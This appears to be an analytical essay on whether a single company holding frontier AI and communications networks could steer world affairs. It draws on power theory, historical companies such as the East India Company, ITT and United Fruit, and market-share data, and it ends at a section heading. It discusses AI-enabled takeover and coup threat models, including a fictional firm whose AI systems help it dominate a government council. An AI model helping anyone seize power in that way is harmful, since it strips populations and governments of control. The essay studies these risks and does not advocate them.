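# Corporate power through AI and communications networks, and whether one company could steer world outcomes

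## The question and the terms it needs

Corporate power over governments is an old subject in politics and economics. Since about 2014, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether one transnational company could gain decisive influence over states, and even choose how world events turn out, if it controlled both the most capable AI and the communications networks those states rely on. Private companies already own many of the cables, satellites, data centres and AI models that governments use, but how much power over governments this ownership gives them is disputed.

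The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the idea of a single AI project so far ahead of the others that it could take over the world. The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a company that does this. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that large technology companies had become powers in their own right. Two works from 2025 discussed small groups that might use AI to seize power: a paper on AI-enabled coups from the research organisation Forethought, and *Extreme power concentration*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours. In 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra examined how much power a lead in AI could give one company.

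### Blocking, lasting concessions and steering

The claim that a company has power over states can mean three different things. The weakest is that the company can block or delay something a state wants. For example, a satellite operator may halt a military operation in a border region by refusing coverage there. The operator does not control what happens next, because the state may find another supplier, abandon the plan or seize the operator's ground stations.

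A stronger claim is that the company can win lasting concessions from many states. For example, twenty governments might drop a tax on digital services because the company threatens to leave, and not restore it even after they have had years to look for alternatives.

The strongest claim is that the company can steer, meaning that it can reliably bring about the outcomes it chooses across many states, against resistance. Such a company might decide who wins a war, or which rules bind AI developers everywhere, while several large governments worked against it. Evidence that a company can block outcomes is poor evidence that it can steer them. For example, lorry drivers can bring a capital to a standstill by striking, but that doesn't give them the power to run the country.

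Common definitions of power are broad enough to cover all of this. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not, so winning a single tax concession would count. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow Max Weber in asking whether an actor can secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Steering world outcomes is close to Weber's idea, applied to many states at once. Resistance matters because a company that lobbies for what a government already wanted will look powerful but may have changed nothing.

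The most extreme form of power, beyond steering, is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough to allow complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short EA Forum reference entry, notes that such a lead is relative to its time. A weapon able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination also takes more than the ability to wreck one's enemies, which several nuclear-armed states have without ruling the world. The dominant party may also need to be safe from attack, both now and later.

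The American monopoly of the atomic bomb after 1945 is the obvious historical test. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader thought the monopoly would have been enough for world domination if the United States had used it without restraint. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have fought on. In the comment that bears on companies, KatjaGrace said that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so.

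A company does not need a decisive strategic advantage to steer world outcomes. It might get its way only on the few matters it cares about. It might also work with governments against everyone else, which is why Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration by its effect on people. In their definition, AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority, and the arrangement then becomes impossible to contest or reverse.

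### The layers of networks and AI

When a ministry official asks an AI system a question, the question travels through equipment that several companies own. Each company can see and refuse different things, depending on which layer of that equipment it owns.

| Layer | What it does | What its owner can refuse or see |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | Carry most data between cities and continents, as light in glass fibre | Can close a route; sees how much traffic flows where, and the content of anything unencrypted |
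| Satellites | Connect ships, aircraft, battlefields and places that cables do not reach | Can switch off a region or a single terminal |
| Mobile networks | Link phones to the cables by radio | Can cut off a subscriber; knows roughly where each phone is |
| Cloud data centres | Rent out storage and computing power | Can close an account, along with the files and software in it |
| Chips | Do the calculations that train and run AI | Can refuse new sales; chips already sold usually keep working |
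| AI models | Answer questions, write software and carry out tasks | Can deny access or alter the model; sees users' requests if it runs the model itself |
| Applications | Provide search, messaging, social media and assistants | Can rank, hide or remove material; sees what people read and write |

Writers on AI use "compute" to mean specialised chips and data centres together, and "frontier AI" to mean the most capable models at a given time, including unreleased ones. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. A company cannot easily take back parameters it has published or chips it has sold.

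A few companies supply most of the chips and computing power that AI depends on. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. These companies depend on one another. Nvidia designs chips and relies on TSMC to make them, and the cloud companies buy from both. A single company would have to acquire several strong positions at once, which economists call vertical integration.

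### Chokepoints, panopticons and two kinds of state

Networks tend to develop hubs, and *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives several reasons. Newcomers are more likely to connect to a point that already has many connections, a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and operators save money by routing traffic through a centre. Once a hub exists, anyone who leaves without the others is worse off. Facebook kept its users when rivals offered more privacy, because switching made little sense unless their friends switched too. Banks around the world send payment instructions through one messaging service, SWIFT, for much the same reason.

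Farrell and Newman describe two kinds of power that come from hubs. The chokepoint effect is power gained by being able to cut others off from a network they need. The panopticon effect is power gained by seeing the information that passes through a network one hosts. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could watch all the inmates. The force of a cut-off depends heavily on substitution time, which is how long a user needs to replace the service. A ministry that can change suppliers in a week has far less to fear from a cut-off than one that needs five years.

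In Farrell and Newman's account, these levers belong to states. Businesses build hubs for profit, without intending them as tools of coercion, and governments with legal authority over the hubs then use them that way. That authority has limits. The United States and its allies could both draw information from SWIFT and shut countries out of it. As of 2019, Washington could also oblige internet companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut another state off.

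Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses a broader definition, in which any "actor" may exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition covers companies, which makes practical sense because their own engineers turn the service on or off. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. Large states have more ways to respond to such a threat.

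How a state can respond to a company depends on whether it is the company's home state or a host state. The home state is the state whose law and force reach the company's headquarters and owners. A host state is any other state where the company operates. A host state can ban the service, fine the local subsidiary or seize equipment on its territory, while the home state can act against the people who give the orders. AI companies are likely to have only a few home states. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%.

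Farrell and Newman also exempt some markets from their theory. Hubs are unlikely to form where many suppliers sell the same commodity and buyers need no shared infrastructure. Whether the theory applies to AI models therefore depends largely on whether they become such a commodity or a service that only one or two companies can provide.

### What a company holds and what it must obtain from others

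Mann divides social power into four sources. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming what nature provides. Military power is organised violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which is the distinctive function of states. Mann treats military and political power as separate. Domhoff supports this distinction in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* by pointing out that many states never controlled all the armed forces on their territory, and that armies have often overthrown the governments they served.

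A network operator holds economic power directly. Its ideological power is weaker because a cable carries opposing views equally well, although an operator that also owns applications can decide which views people see. An AI developer comes closer to ideological power because its models write the answers they deliver. Neither has political power of its own. Operators need permission from states to use radio frequencies and bring cables ashore, and they rely on state courts to enforce their contracts. Neither commands an army, though both may sell services that armies come to need.

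Companies can try to obtain the kinds of power they lack. Domhoff stresses that one kind of power converts into another, as when money buys political influence or an army captures a state. Mann is more cautious, and holds that no source of power can determine the structure of a society alone. His view of modern science bears directly on AI developers. He argues that science creates great techniques of power, which then serve people who already hold other kinds of power, as when economic, political and military leaders took over nuclear energy from the scientists.

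80,000 Hours gives a reason why AI might break this pattern. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI systems could do such work, the owner of the best systems would depend far less on other people's consent. This is a conjecture about systems that can replace whole workforces, including soldiers and officials. Without such systems, Mann's pattern should hold, and an AI developer will need the cooperation of people whom others command.

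Any one company's economic power is currently modest on a world scale. 80,000 Hours estimates that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* cites International Monetary Fund projections of $123.6 trillion for world output in 2026, so 1% is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. The United States accounts for $31.8 trillion, or about 26%. A company's stock-market value is a poor comparison with these figures because it reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while output measures a single year's production.

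In KatjaGrace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar calculation for a team with a billion-dollar budget. If the team became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing other people's. The main exception he allowed was a sudden change in which resources are valuable. If capacity for AI research quickly went from a minor resource to the most important one, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

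### The argument as a chain

With these terms in place, the case for a company that steers world outcomes runs as follows.

1. One company comes to control both frontier AI and networks that many states need.
2. States cannot replace its services quickly, so the threat of withdrawal wins concessions from them.
3. The company learns from the information it carries, and its applications and models shape what officials and the public believe.
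4. Its AI pulls so far ahead that rivals cannot catch up by research, purchase, copying or spying.
5. The lead earns it wealth on the scale of a large state, or more.
6. It turns dependence, information and wealth into influence over what governments do, including their use of force, while its leaders keep control of the company and its AI.
7. Neither the home state nor the host states stop it in time, whether by law, seizure or force.
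8. It brings about the outcomes it chooses across many states, against resistance.

Blocking requires only control of one network and a user with a long substitution time. To win lasting concessions, a company needs substitution times to stay long for years, while the governments concerned have strong reasons to shorten them. Steering requires most of the chain, but the middle steps can partly replace one another. A company might become immensely rich without shaping anyone's opinions, or hold a great lead in AI without owning a satellite. 80,000 Hours says that the experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most, and it worries chiefly about combinations, in which wealth buys political influence and control of information hides the process from people who would object. Every version of the argument must show how the company could turn private advantage into government action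 and escape the states that object, because neither step has an alternative.

80,000 Hours illustrates the course of events with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its systems learn to do AI research as well as people can, which leads to an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The American government, afraid of losing to China, puts all the country's AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could dictate terms to other nations but don't need to, because their systems draft the proposals and evaluate the options.

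In this story, the American government brings Apex inside the state because it fears a foreign rival, so the strongest force that could have stopped the company is on its side from the beginning.

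## What earlier companies did with territory, cables and money

Apex is fictional, so the nearest thing to evidence about its prospects is the record of real companies that governed territory, owned telegraph lines or spent money to change foreign governments. Each had one or two of the advantages that Apex is assumed to combine.

### The East India Company

In 1600 Elizabeth I granted the East India Company, a group of 218 London merchants, a fifteen-year monopoly of English trade with Asia. William Dalrymple (2015) notes in *The East India Company* that the charter allowed the Company to wage war but did not mention holding territory overseas. In *The Company-State*, Philip Stern (2011) traces how the Company was already collecting taxes, managing public health and making war long before its conquests of the 1750s. He disputes the familiar story of a trading firm that later turned into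 a government.

None of this gave the Company power over the Mughal empire, which then ruled most of India. The Company tried force in the 1680s and lost. The emperor Aurangzeb's forces besieged Bombay, and in 1690 the Company had to pay an indemnity and ask for pardon before it could trade again.

Mughal power then collapsed. In 1739 the Persian ruler Nadir Shah defeated the imperial army and carried off treasure worth £87.5 million at the time, by Dalrymple's estimate. That money had held the empire together, and without it the provinces soon had to manage on their own. At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,100 Company troops against a Bengali army of roughly 50,000. He won, with 27 of his men killed, because several opposing commanders had agreed beforehand to change sides. The Company put one of them, Mir Jafar, on the throne of Bengal, and Clive moved £2.5 million from the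 defeated rulers into the Company's treasury.

After another victory, at Buxar in 1764, Clive dictated terms to the emperor Shah Alam. In 1765 the emperor gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive told the directors to expect about £1.65 million a year from it after costs. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Within a few years 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers were ruling Bengal. By 1803 the Company had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's own, and controlled most of India south of Delhi.

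The British state helped the Company throughout. Royal Navy ships and a regiment of the king's army fought alongside the Company's troops in 1757, and Dalrymple thinks Parliament's support was perhaps the most important reason for the Company's success. Nearly a quarter of MPs owned Company stock when they voted that the *diwani* belonged to the Company and not to the Crown.

In 1772, seven years after the grant, the Company was close to bankruptcy. War, famine and heavy taxation had ruined Bengal, and the land revenue fell far short of what the directors expected. During a European banking crisis that year, the Company had debts of £1.5 million and owed the Crown another £1 million in tax. It could not borrow enough from the Bank of England and asked the government for a rescue. Parliament agreed, and used this and later opportunities to take over the Company in stages.

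| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the Company £1.4 million, limited its dividends, created a governor-general for Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on Indian government |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could change the Company's orders on war, revenue and administration |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea, and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over its territories |
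| 1833 | Ended its remaining monopoly, in tea and the China trade, and closed its commercial business, leaving it to govern India on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory, army and powers to the Crown |

Those steps took eighty-five years. Raianu (2025), discussing Stern's work, places the turning point early in the nineteenth century, when a centralising British state began to take charge of the empire. In May 1857, many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. The British suppressed the revolt with great brutality, and Parliament then removed the Company from government.

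The Company could steer events in India, where it deposed rulers, set taxes and chose its wars. It is less clear that the directors in London could, because letters took around half a year to arrive and governors in India started wars that nobody in London had ordered. The Company never had this kind of power over Britain. Its money bought seats and votes in Parliament, which delayed reform for years, but Parliament set the terms when the Company ran out of cash and again when its soldiers rebelled. The Company depended on soldiers who could rebel, and 80,000 Hours thinks AI might remove this kind of weakness.

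### Telegraphs, cables and the news

By 1866 the Western Union Telegraph Company had absorbed its main American rivals. The Associated Press, then an alliance of regional newspaper groups, sent its reports over Western Union's wires on favourable terms and agreed in return not to use competing lines. Menahem Blondheim describes the partnership in *News over the Wires* (1994). Western Union could read much of the country's urgent private correspondence, and the Associated Press supplied the same reports to newspapers across the country.

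In the presidential election of 1876 the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won about 250,000 more votes than the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. He had 184 of the 185 electoral votes he needed, and 20 more were in dispute. Congress appointed a commission, which gave all 20 to Hayes by eight votes to seven.

Historians can document that William Henry Smith, who managed the Western Associated Press, was a friend of Hayes and worked for his nomination and election, and that Western Union gave telegrams to congressional committees that had subpoenaed them. In 1878 the *New York Tribune* decoded and published some of these telegrams, exposing Democratic attempts to buy electoral votes. A more serious allegation, which Tim Wu repeated in *The Master Switch* (2010), is harder to establish: that Western Union secretly passed Democratic telegrams to Hayes's side while the result was still open. Nobody has shown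 that leaks or slanted reports changed the outcome. Tilden lost by one electoral vote, so even a small influence could have done so. If leaks or slanted reports did change it, they decided a nearly even contest, which is much easier than getting a chosen candidate elected against a clear majority.

Western Union's position weakened as rival telegraph lines and then the long-distance telephone gave customers alternatives. In 1910 Congress put telegraph companies under federal regulation. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that the Associated Press's membership rules broke antitrust law. The Associated Press remained important but lost the power to shut out its members' competitors.

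In 1870 three European news agencies, Havas in Paris, Reuters in London and Wolff in Berlin, signed an agreement that divided the world between them. Each had the exclusive right to sell the group's news in its own territory. Reuters took the British Empire and much of Asia, Havas took France and southern Europe, and Wolff took Germany and much of northern and eastern Europe. Newspapers in one territory therefore got their news of the others largely through agencies they could not choose. Kent Cooper, who ran the Associated Press from 1925, complained that Reuters gave foreigners a picture of America full of lynchings and Indian wars. He may have been right about the selection, but nobody measured its effect on foreign opinion.

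The agencies also depended on governments. The Prussian government secretly subsidised Wolff and gained influence over its political news, and the French government was an important customer of Havas. The First World War cut Wolff off from its partners, and American agencies grew by selling news in places that the cartel had reserved for its members. The cartel ended in 1934, when Reuters accepted open competition with the Associated Press. By then the Nazi government had merged Wolff into a state agency.

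In *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), the historian Daniel Headrick estimates that British owners held about two-thirds of the world's undersea cables in 1892. The largest group was John Pender's Eastern Telegraph Company, whose lines ran from Britain to India, Australia and East Asia. In peacetime the companies carried messages for anyone who paid, including foreign governments. They could set prices and choose routes, but they did not try to win concessions from great powers by threatening to disconnect them.

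The British government did use the cables for political ends. During the Boer War, which began in 1899, it censored messages to southern Africa and stopped foreigners from sending them in code. Other powers took this as a warning. Germany had its own cable to the United States by 1900 and a second by 1904, but in August 1914 a British ship cut Germany's cables in the Channel, which left it relying on radio and on lines that other countries controlled. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He had sent it through an American diplomatic channel that passed through Britain. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war, though German submarine attacks on shipping probably mattered more.

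The British state used the cable companies' networks to monitor messages and to cut off access, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects. Its permits for bringing cables ashore let it take control of them in an emergency. The companies lost commercial strength in the late 1920s, when shortwave radio began to carry messages around the world at far lower prices. The government arranged a merger of the cable and radio businesses in 1929 and nationalised the resulting company, Cable & Wireless, in 1947.

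### ITT in Chile

International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) was an American conglomerate with 400,000 employees in 90 countries. *US and ITT in Chile* (1973), a file of press cuttings kept by the CIA, values ITT's 70% share of Chile's telephone company at $153 million. ITT's revenue in 1972 was about $8.6 billion. The population and income per head given in the Senate Select Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) imply that Chile's total output in 1970 was about $8.4 billion. This comparison overstates ITT's size because revenue includes payments to suppliers, but ITT was still very large relative to Chile.

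Salvador Allende, a Marxist, ran for president of Chile in 1970 on a promise to nationalise major industries, and ITT expected to lose its telephone company there. According to the Senate Select Committee, a CIA officer in Santiago told ITT's representatives in July that the conservative candidate, Jorge Alessandri, could use financial help. John McCone, a former CIA director who sat on ITT's board, then telephoned the agency's director. ITT offered the CIA $1 million to spend on Alessandri's campaign. The CIA turned the money down but advised ITT on how to deliver its own funds safely. ITT passed on at least $350,000, and other American companies gave roughly as much. Alessandri lost to Allende by 34.9% to 36.3%.

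No candidate had won a majority, so the Chilean Congress had to choose the president. ITT offered $1 million towards any US government plan to stop Allende. According to newspaper reports in *US and ITT in Chile*, a senior CIA official responded with a scheme to create economic chaos, in which banks would delay loans and companies would withdraw technical help. ITT rejected the scheme as unworkable, and other companies and banks that heard of it also declined to take part. Meanwhile, President Nixon had ordered the CIA to keep Allende out of office. The agency encouraged several groups of military plotters, one of which killed the army's commander in a failed kidnapping. Allende became president anyway, and in 1971 his government took over management of the telephone company.

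The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT* quotes ITT's chairman, Harold Geneen, telling a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that his company had taken no steps to block Allende's election. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the later finding about the $350,000. He was franker with shareholders, telling them he was only sorry that ITT had failed to persuade Washington to take a stronger position.

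In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew Allende. The Senate Select Committee found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in the coup, but it found that the CIA had spent $8 million in Chile over the previous three years, much of it on opposition parties and newspapers, and had kept in contact with officers who were plotting. The new military government later agreed to pay ITT for its stake in the telephone company and the debts owed to it, as Dow Jones News Service's *ITT Settles Chile Claims with OPIC* reported. ITT gained from the coup, but nothing in the Senate record shows that it caused the coup. Its own efforts had failed to change who became president or to keep its control of the telephone company.

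The affair also damaged ITT at home. In 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published ITT's internal papers about Chile, and the Senate hearings followed. The subcommittee's chairman, Frank Church, concluded that ITT had apparently broken no law, so he and other senators introduced a bill to make such offers of money a crime.

### United Fruit in Guatemala

United Fruit had a stronger position in Guatemala than ITT ever had in Chile. Guatemala was a small, weak state, and by the late 1940s the Boston company controlled its banana industry, its telegraph system and 690 of its 719 miles of railway.

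This did not protect United Fruit from land reform. Gedda (2004), in *50 Years Ago in Guatemala*, reports that President Jacobo Árbenz's government expropriated about 200,000 acres of the company's land and offered $600,000 in compensation, based on the low values the company had declared for tax. United Fruit protested and hired well-connected lobbyists in Washington. In June 1954 a small rebel force that the CIA had organised invaded Guatemala, the army declined to defend Árbenz, and he resigned.

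Historians disagree about how much United Fruit had to do with the coup. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argue that the company played a decisive part in persuading the Eisenhower administration to act. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, both owned United Fruit stock, but it finds no proof that the company organised or carried out the coup. Other historians think Washington acted because it feared communism and mistook Árbenz, a nationalist, for a Soviet ally. José Manuel Fortuny, a communist leader close to Árbenz, later said that the Americans would have overthrown them even if Guatemala had grown no bananas. Moulton (2023), in *Anti-Communist Bananas*, observes that popular accounts still return to whether and how United Fruit influenced the decision.

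Within a week of Árbenz's resignation, the Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, which counts against the idea that the company controlled US policy. In 1958 United Fruit agreed to a settlement that required it to set up a competitor, and in 1972 it sold its Guatemalan plantations to Del Monte. Its lobbying may well have made the administration more willing to act against Árbenz, but the company could not protect its monopoly from the same administration.

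### Weak host states and strong home states

When these companies prevailed over a foreign government, the government was weak and a strong home state was helping the company or letting it proceed. One way to test this pattern is to look for cases where one condition was missing.

A strong host state could defeat a company, as Aurangzeb defeated the East India Company. Even a fairly weak host state could prevail if the company's home state held back. In 1938 Mexico nationalised the property of American and British oil companies, which responded with a boycott. The Roosevelt administration wanted good relations with Mexico as war approached, so it settled for compensation, and the companies never got the oilfields back. Home states also acted against their own companies. Parliament dismantled the East India Company, and the US Justice Department broke up United Fruit's monopoly.

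A sceptic could reply that the home states were mainly responsible and would have acted without the companies. Guatemala can't be used to test this, because United Fruit and Washington wanted the same thing. Chile is more informative, because ITT and Washington sometimes disagreed. The CIA turned down ITT's money, and ITT rejected the CIA's plan. Washington then kept plotting against Allende without ITT, which had no comparable way to continue alone. In India the Company played a much larger part, since it raised the taxes and commanded most of the troops.

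If the pattern carries over to AI, an American AI company could gain a lot from small states as long as the US government approved, but little from China or the US government itself. The pattern might not carry over, because all these earlier companies needed large numbers of people to fight or work for them, and most relied on a state for the force they used.

The cases also don't show how often companies gain such power. Historians and campaigners remember the East India Company because it conquered so much. European governments chartered dozens of overseas trading companies, and only a few, such as the English and Dutch East India companies, came to rule large populations. Nobody knows how many modern firms could have tried to change a government, how many did try, or how many succeeded. Three successes in a hand-picked list of six would be consistent with three successes in six attempts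 or in six thousand. Guatemala and Chile are also not independent cases, since both involved the same home state and intelligence agency during the Cold War.

The surviving records can make companies look less or more influential than they were. The public knows about ITT's offers because someone leaked its papers to a columnist and the Senate then compelled witnesses to testify. A company that succeeded quietly might have left no record like this, and the many companies that asked their government for help and got no reply might not have left one either.

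## How networks and AI come under one company

SpaceX runs most of the world's satellites and Nvidia sells most of its AI chips, largely because big suppliers in their markets have lower costs than small ones and because some of the things a newcomer needs are scarce. The East India Company, by contrast, got its monopoly from a royal charter.

### Costs, scarce inputs and integration

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every hour and a half, so a company that wants to offer continuous internet access in Kenya alone needs enough of them to cover most of the planet. It has to pay for nearly all of them before it signs up its first customer. After that, each extra customer costs little more than a dish and some support. Iridium, a satellite phone service that Motorola launched in the late 1990s, failed to recover its initial cost. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific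 internet registry APNIC, writes in *Direct‑to‑device and the return of LEO ambitions* (APNIC, 2026) that Iridium's backers spent $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites, but too few people bought the expensive handsets. After the bankruptcy, a buyer got the system for a few tens of millions.

AI models have similar economics. A developer pays once to train a model and can then offer it to any number of people. Size is less of an advantage than it is for ordinary software, because every answer uses chips and electricity, but the training cost per user still falls as the number of users grows.

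In satellite networks, the advantage shrinks in densely populated areas. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, modelled these networks and found that the number of satellites an operator needs depends on where demand is densest, not on its total number of users. A new customer in empty countryside uses capacity that would otherwise go unused, while one in a suburb competes with neighbours for the same beam. Because the satellites keep moving, the operator can add capacity there only by adding satellites everywhere.

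Newcomers also have to wait for launches. Amazon is building a rival network, Amazon Leo, under a licence from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that required half of its 3,232 satellites to be in orbit by July 2026. Via Satellite's *The Coming Wave of Competition in LEO Constellations* reports that Amazon had launched 212 by the end of February and had asked the FCC that month for two more years. Rocket problems contributed to the delay. According to The Journal of Space Commerce, one of the rockets Amazon had booked was grounded after a fault in February, and another put a different customer's satellite into the wrong orbit in April.

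Radio spectrum is scarce because two operators using the same frequencies in the same place can interfere with each other, so governments license it. Viasat, an older satellite company, told the FCC that a larger fleet would help SpaceX shut others out of orbits and spectrum, as *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites* reports. AI developers compete for chips and electricity. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on the AI supply chain. In each case, a company that secured its supply early keeps it while latecomers wait.

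Vertical integration adds to these advantages. If a launch costs a rocket company $30 million and it charges outsiders $70 million, its own satellite business in effect pays $40 million less than a rival. The rival also suffers the delay if the rocket fails. The Journal of Space Commerce describes Amazon as being in this position relative to Starlink. The rocket company could also refuse to launch rivals' satellites, which economists call foreclosure. SpaceX hasn't done this, and has launched satellites for both Iridium and Amazon. Refusing would lose it revenue and risk an antitrust case, but rivals have to plan for the possibility.

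### Will satellite internet have one dominant operator?

Huston argued at APRICOT 2026, a network operators' conference in Jakarta, that there is little commercial room for a challenger to Starlink. Budde summarises the argument in *From Starlink to the state*. A worldwide network needs many thousands of satellites, possibly tens of thousands. Starlink has a head start, early access to spectrum, its own rockets and a business that sells directly to customers around the world. A challenger would have to build on the same scale while paying more for launches and spreading the cost over fewer customers. Huston expected one company to take most of the market.

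Craig Moffett, a telecoms analyst, agrees that the business looks like a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two. In Broadband Breakfast's *Can Elon Musk Gain a Global Starlink Monopoly?*, he still predicts that there will be several operators, because governments will want their own whatever the economics. China's state-owned Guowang network had launched 216 of a planned 13,952 satellites by about July 2026, according to slides for a meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards. The European Union is paying for a network of 348 satellites.

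National regulators could also stop a single operator from dominating. Huston thinks Iridium failed at first mainly because local phone companies persuaded regulators in country after country to refuse it permission. The market may also be too small. Moffett estimates that a 42,000-satellite Starlink would need about 80 million subscribers to cover its costs. Starlink had 10.3 million in March 2026, according to The News International's *Musk's Starlink service to shake up US mobile market*. It would have to win the rest in towns that already have fibre.

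Huston and Moffett could both be right. Starlink could take nearly all the commercial business while governments keep two or three other networks running at a loss. A loss-making network would still give a state an alternative to Starlink, if the network had enough capacity and the state could get terminals in time.

### Who holds how much of each layer

No single organisation measures all the layers, so the best available figures count different things at different dates. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* gives the size of SpaceX's fleet, and Libnanews' *SpaceX* gives the European Space Agency's count of all working satellites. RCR Wireless' *Starlink is winning the LEO-based internet race in major markets* (2026) reports each provider's share of speed tests by satellite users. Other sources include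 the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's log of rocket launches, cable estimates from the research firm TeleGeography, and Similarweb's measurements of website traffic.

| Layer | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Working satellites, November 2026 | SpaceX: about 70% (11,000 of 15,800) | International Business Times UK; Libnanews |
| Launch | Orbital launches, 2025 | SpaceX: about half | McDowell |
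| Satellite internet | Speed tests by users | Starlink: 97.1% | RCR Wireless |
| Undersea cables | International capacity in use, around 2021 | Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller content companies: about two-thirds | TeleGeography |
| Cloud | Revenue, 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: 63% | Akimitsu |
| AI chips | Sales by value, early 2026 | Nvidia: 83% | Stead and Hobbs |
| Compute | AI computing capacity | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: over two-thirds | Stead and Hobbs |
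| Chatbots | Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | ChatGPT: nearly two-thirds | Similarweb |

The satellite share may be slightly too high, because SpaceX's 11,000 satellites may include some that no longer work. The cable and chatbot figures are old for markets that change this fast, and counts of website visits leave out phone app use.

No company yet dominates both a communications network and AI. SpaceX has a majority, or close to it, in satellites, launch and satellite internet, as does Nvidia in AI chips and OpenAI in chatbots. In cables, cloud and compute, several competing companies hold the large shares.

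### One index for the whole supply chain

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They take each company's percentage share of a market, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. A monopoly scores the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

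Akimitsu applied this index to each layer of the AI supply chain, using data available in July 2026. The scores rise from finished products back towards raw materials. Use of AI models scored about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410, so neither counts as highly concentrated. Chip-design software scored 2,030. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that layer scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into a working AI chip, scored 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that layer scored 10,000. The metal gallium scored 9,804 because China produces 99% of the raw supply.

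Akimitsu counts companies for machines and packaging but countries for minerals, so these scores don't all measure the same thing. The score of 9,804 for gallium means that one state could cut off nearly all the supply, not that one company could. For frontier AI models, counting the organisations that develop them gives a score of about 490, while counting those organisations' home countries gives 5,539 for the first part of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

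The low score for model use also depends on Akimitsu's choice of data, which was traffic through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. The largest provider on OpenRouter had 19% of the traffic, and Chinese models drew about 66%. Developers switch freely between models, but the public's use of AI looks highly concentrated. On Similarweb's January figures, ChatGPT's share alone would add more than 4,000 points to the score.

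Akimitsu also works out what the owner of a scarce input can threaten. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only a tenth of one percent, but the chip can't be made without it. The threat, another case of the chokepoint effect, therefore comes from refusing to supply gallium, as China did when it banned exports to the United States in 2024.

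These findings weaken the case that one company could control the whole chain. Every frontier AI developer depends on ASML and TSMC, and neither runs a communications network or a chatbot. A company that combined the best AI with the largest satellite network would still depend on both, and on the governments that decide what they may export. However, the index scores each layer separately, so it misses the power a company gains by acquiring businesses in several layers. SpaceX's merger with an AI developer changed none of the scores.

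### SpaceX after its merger with xAI

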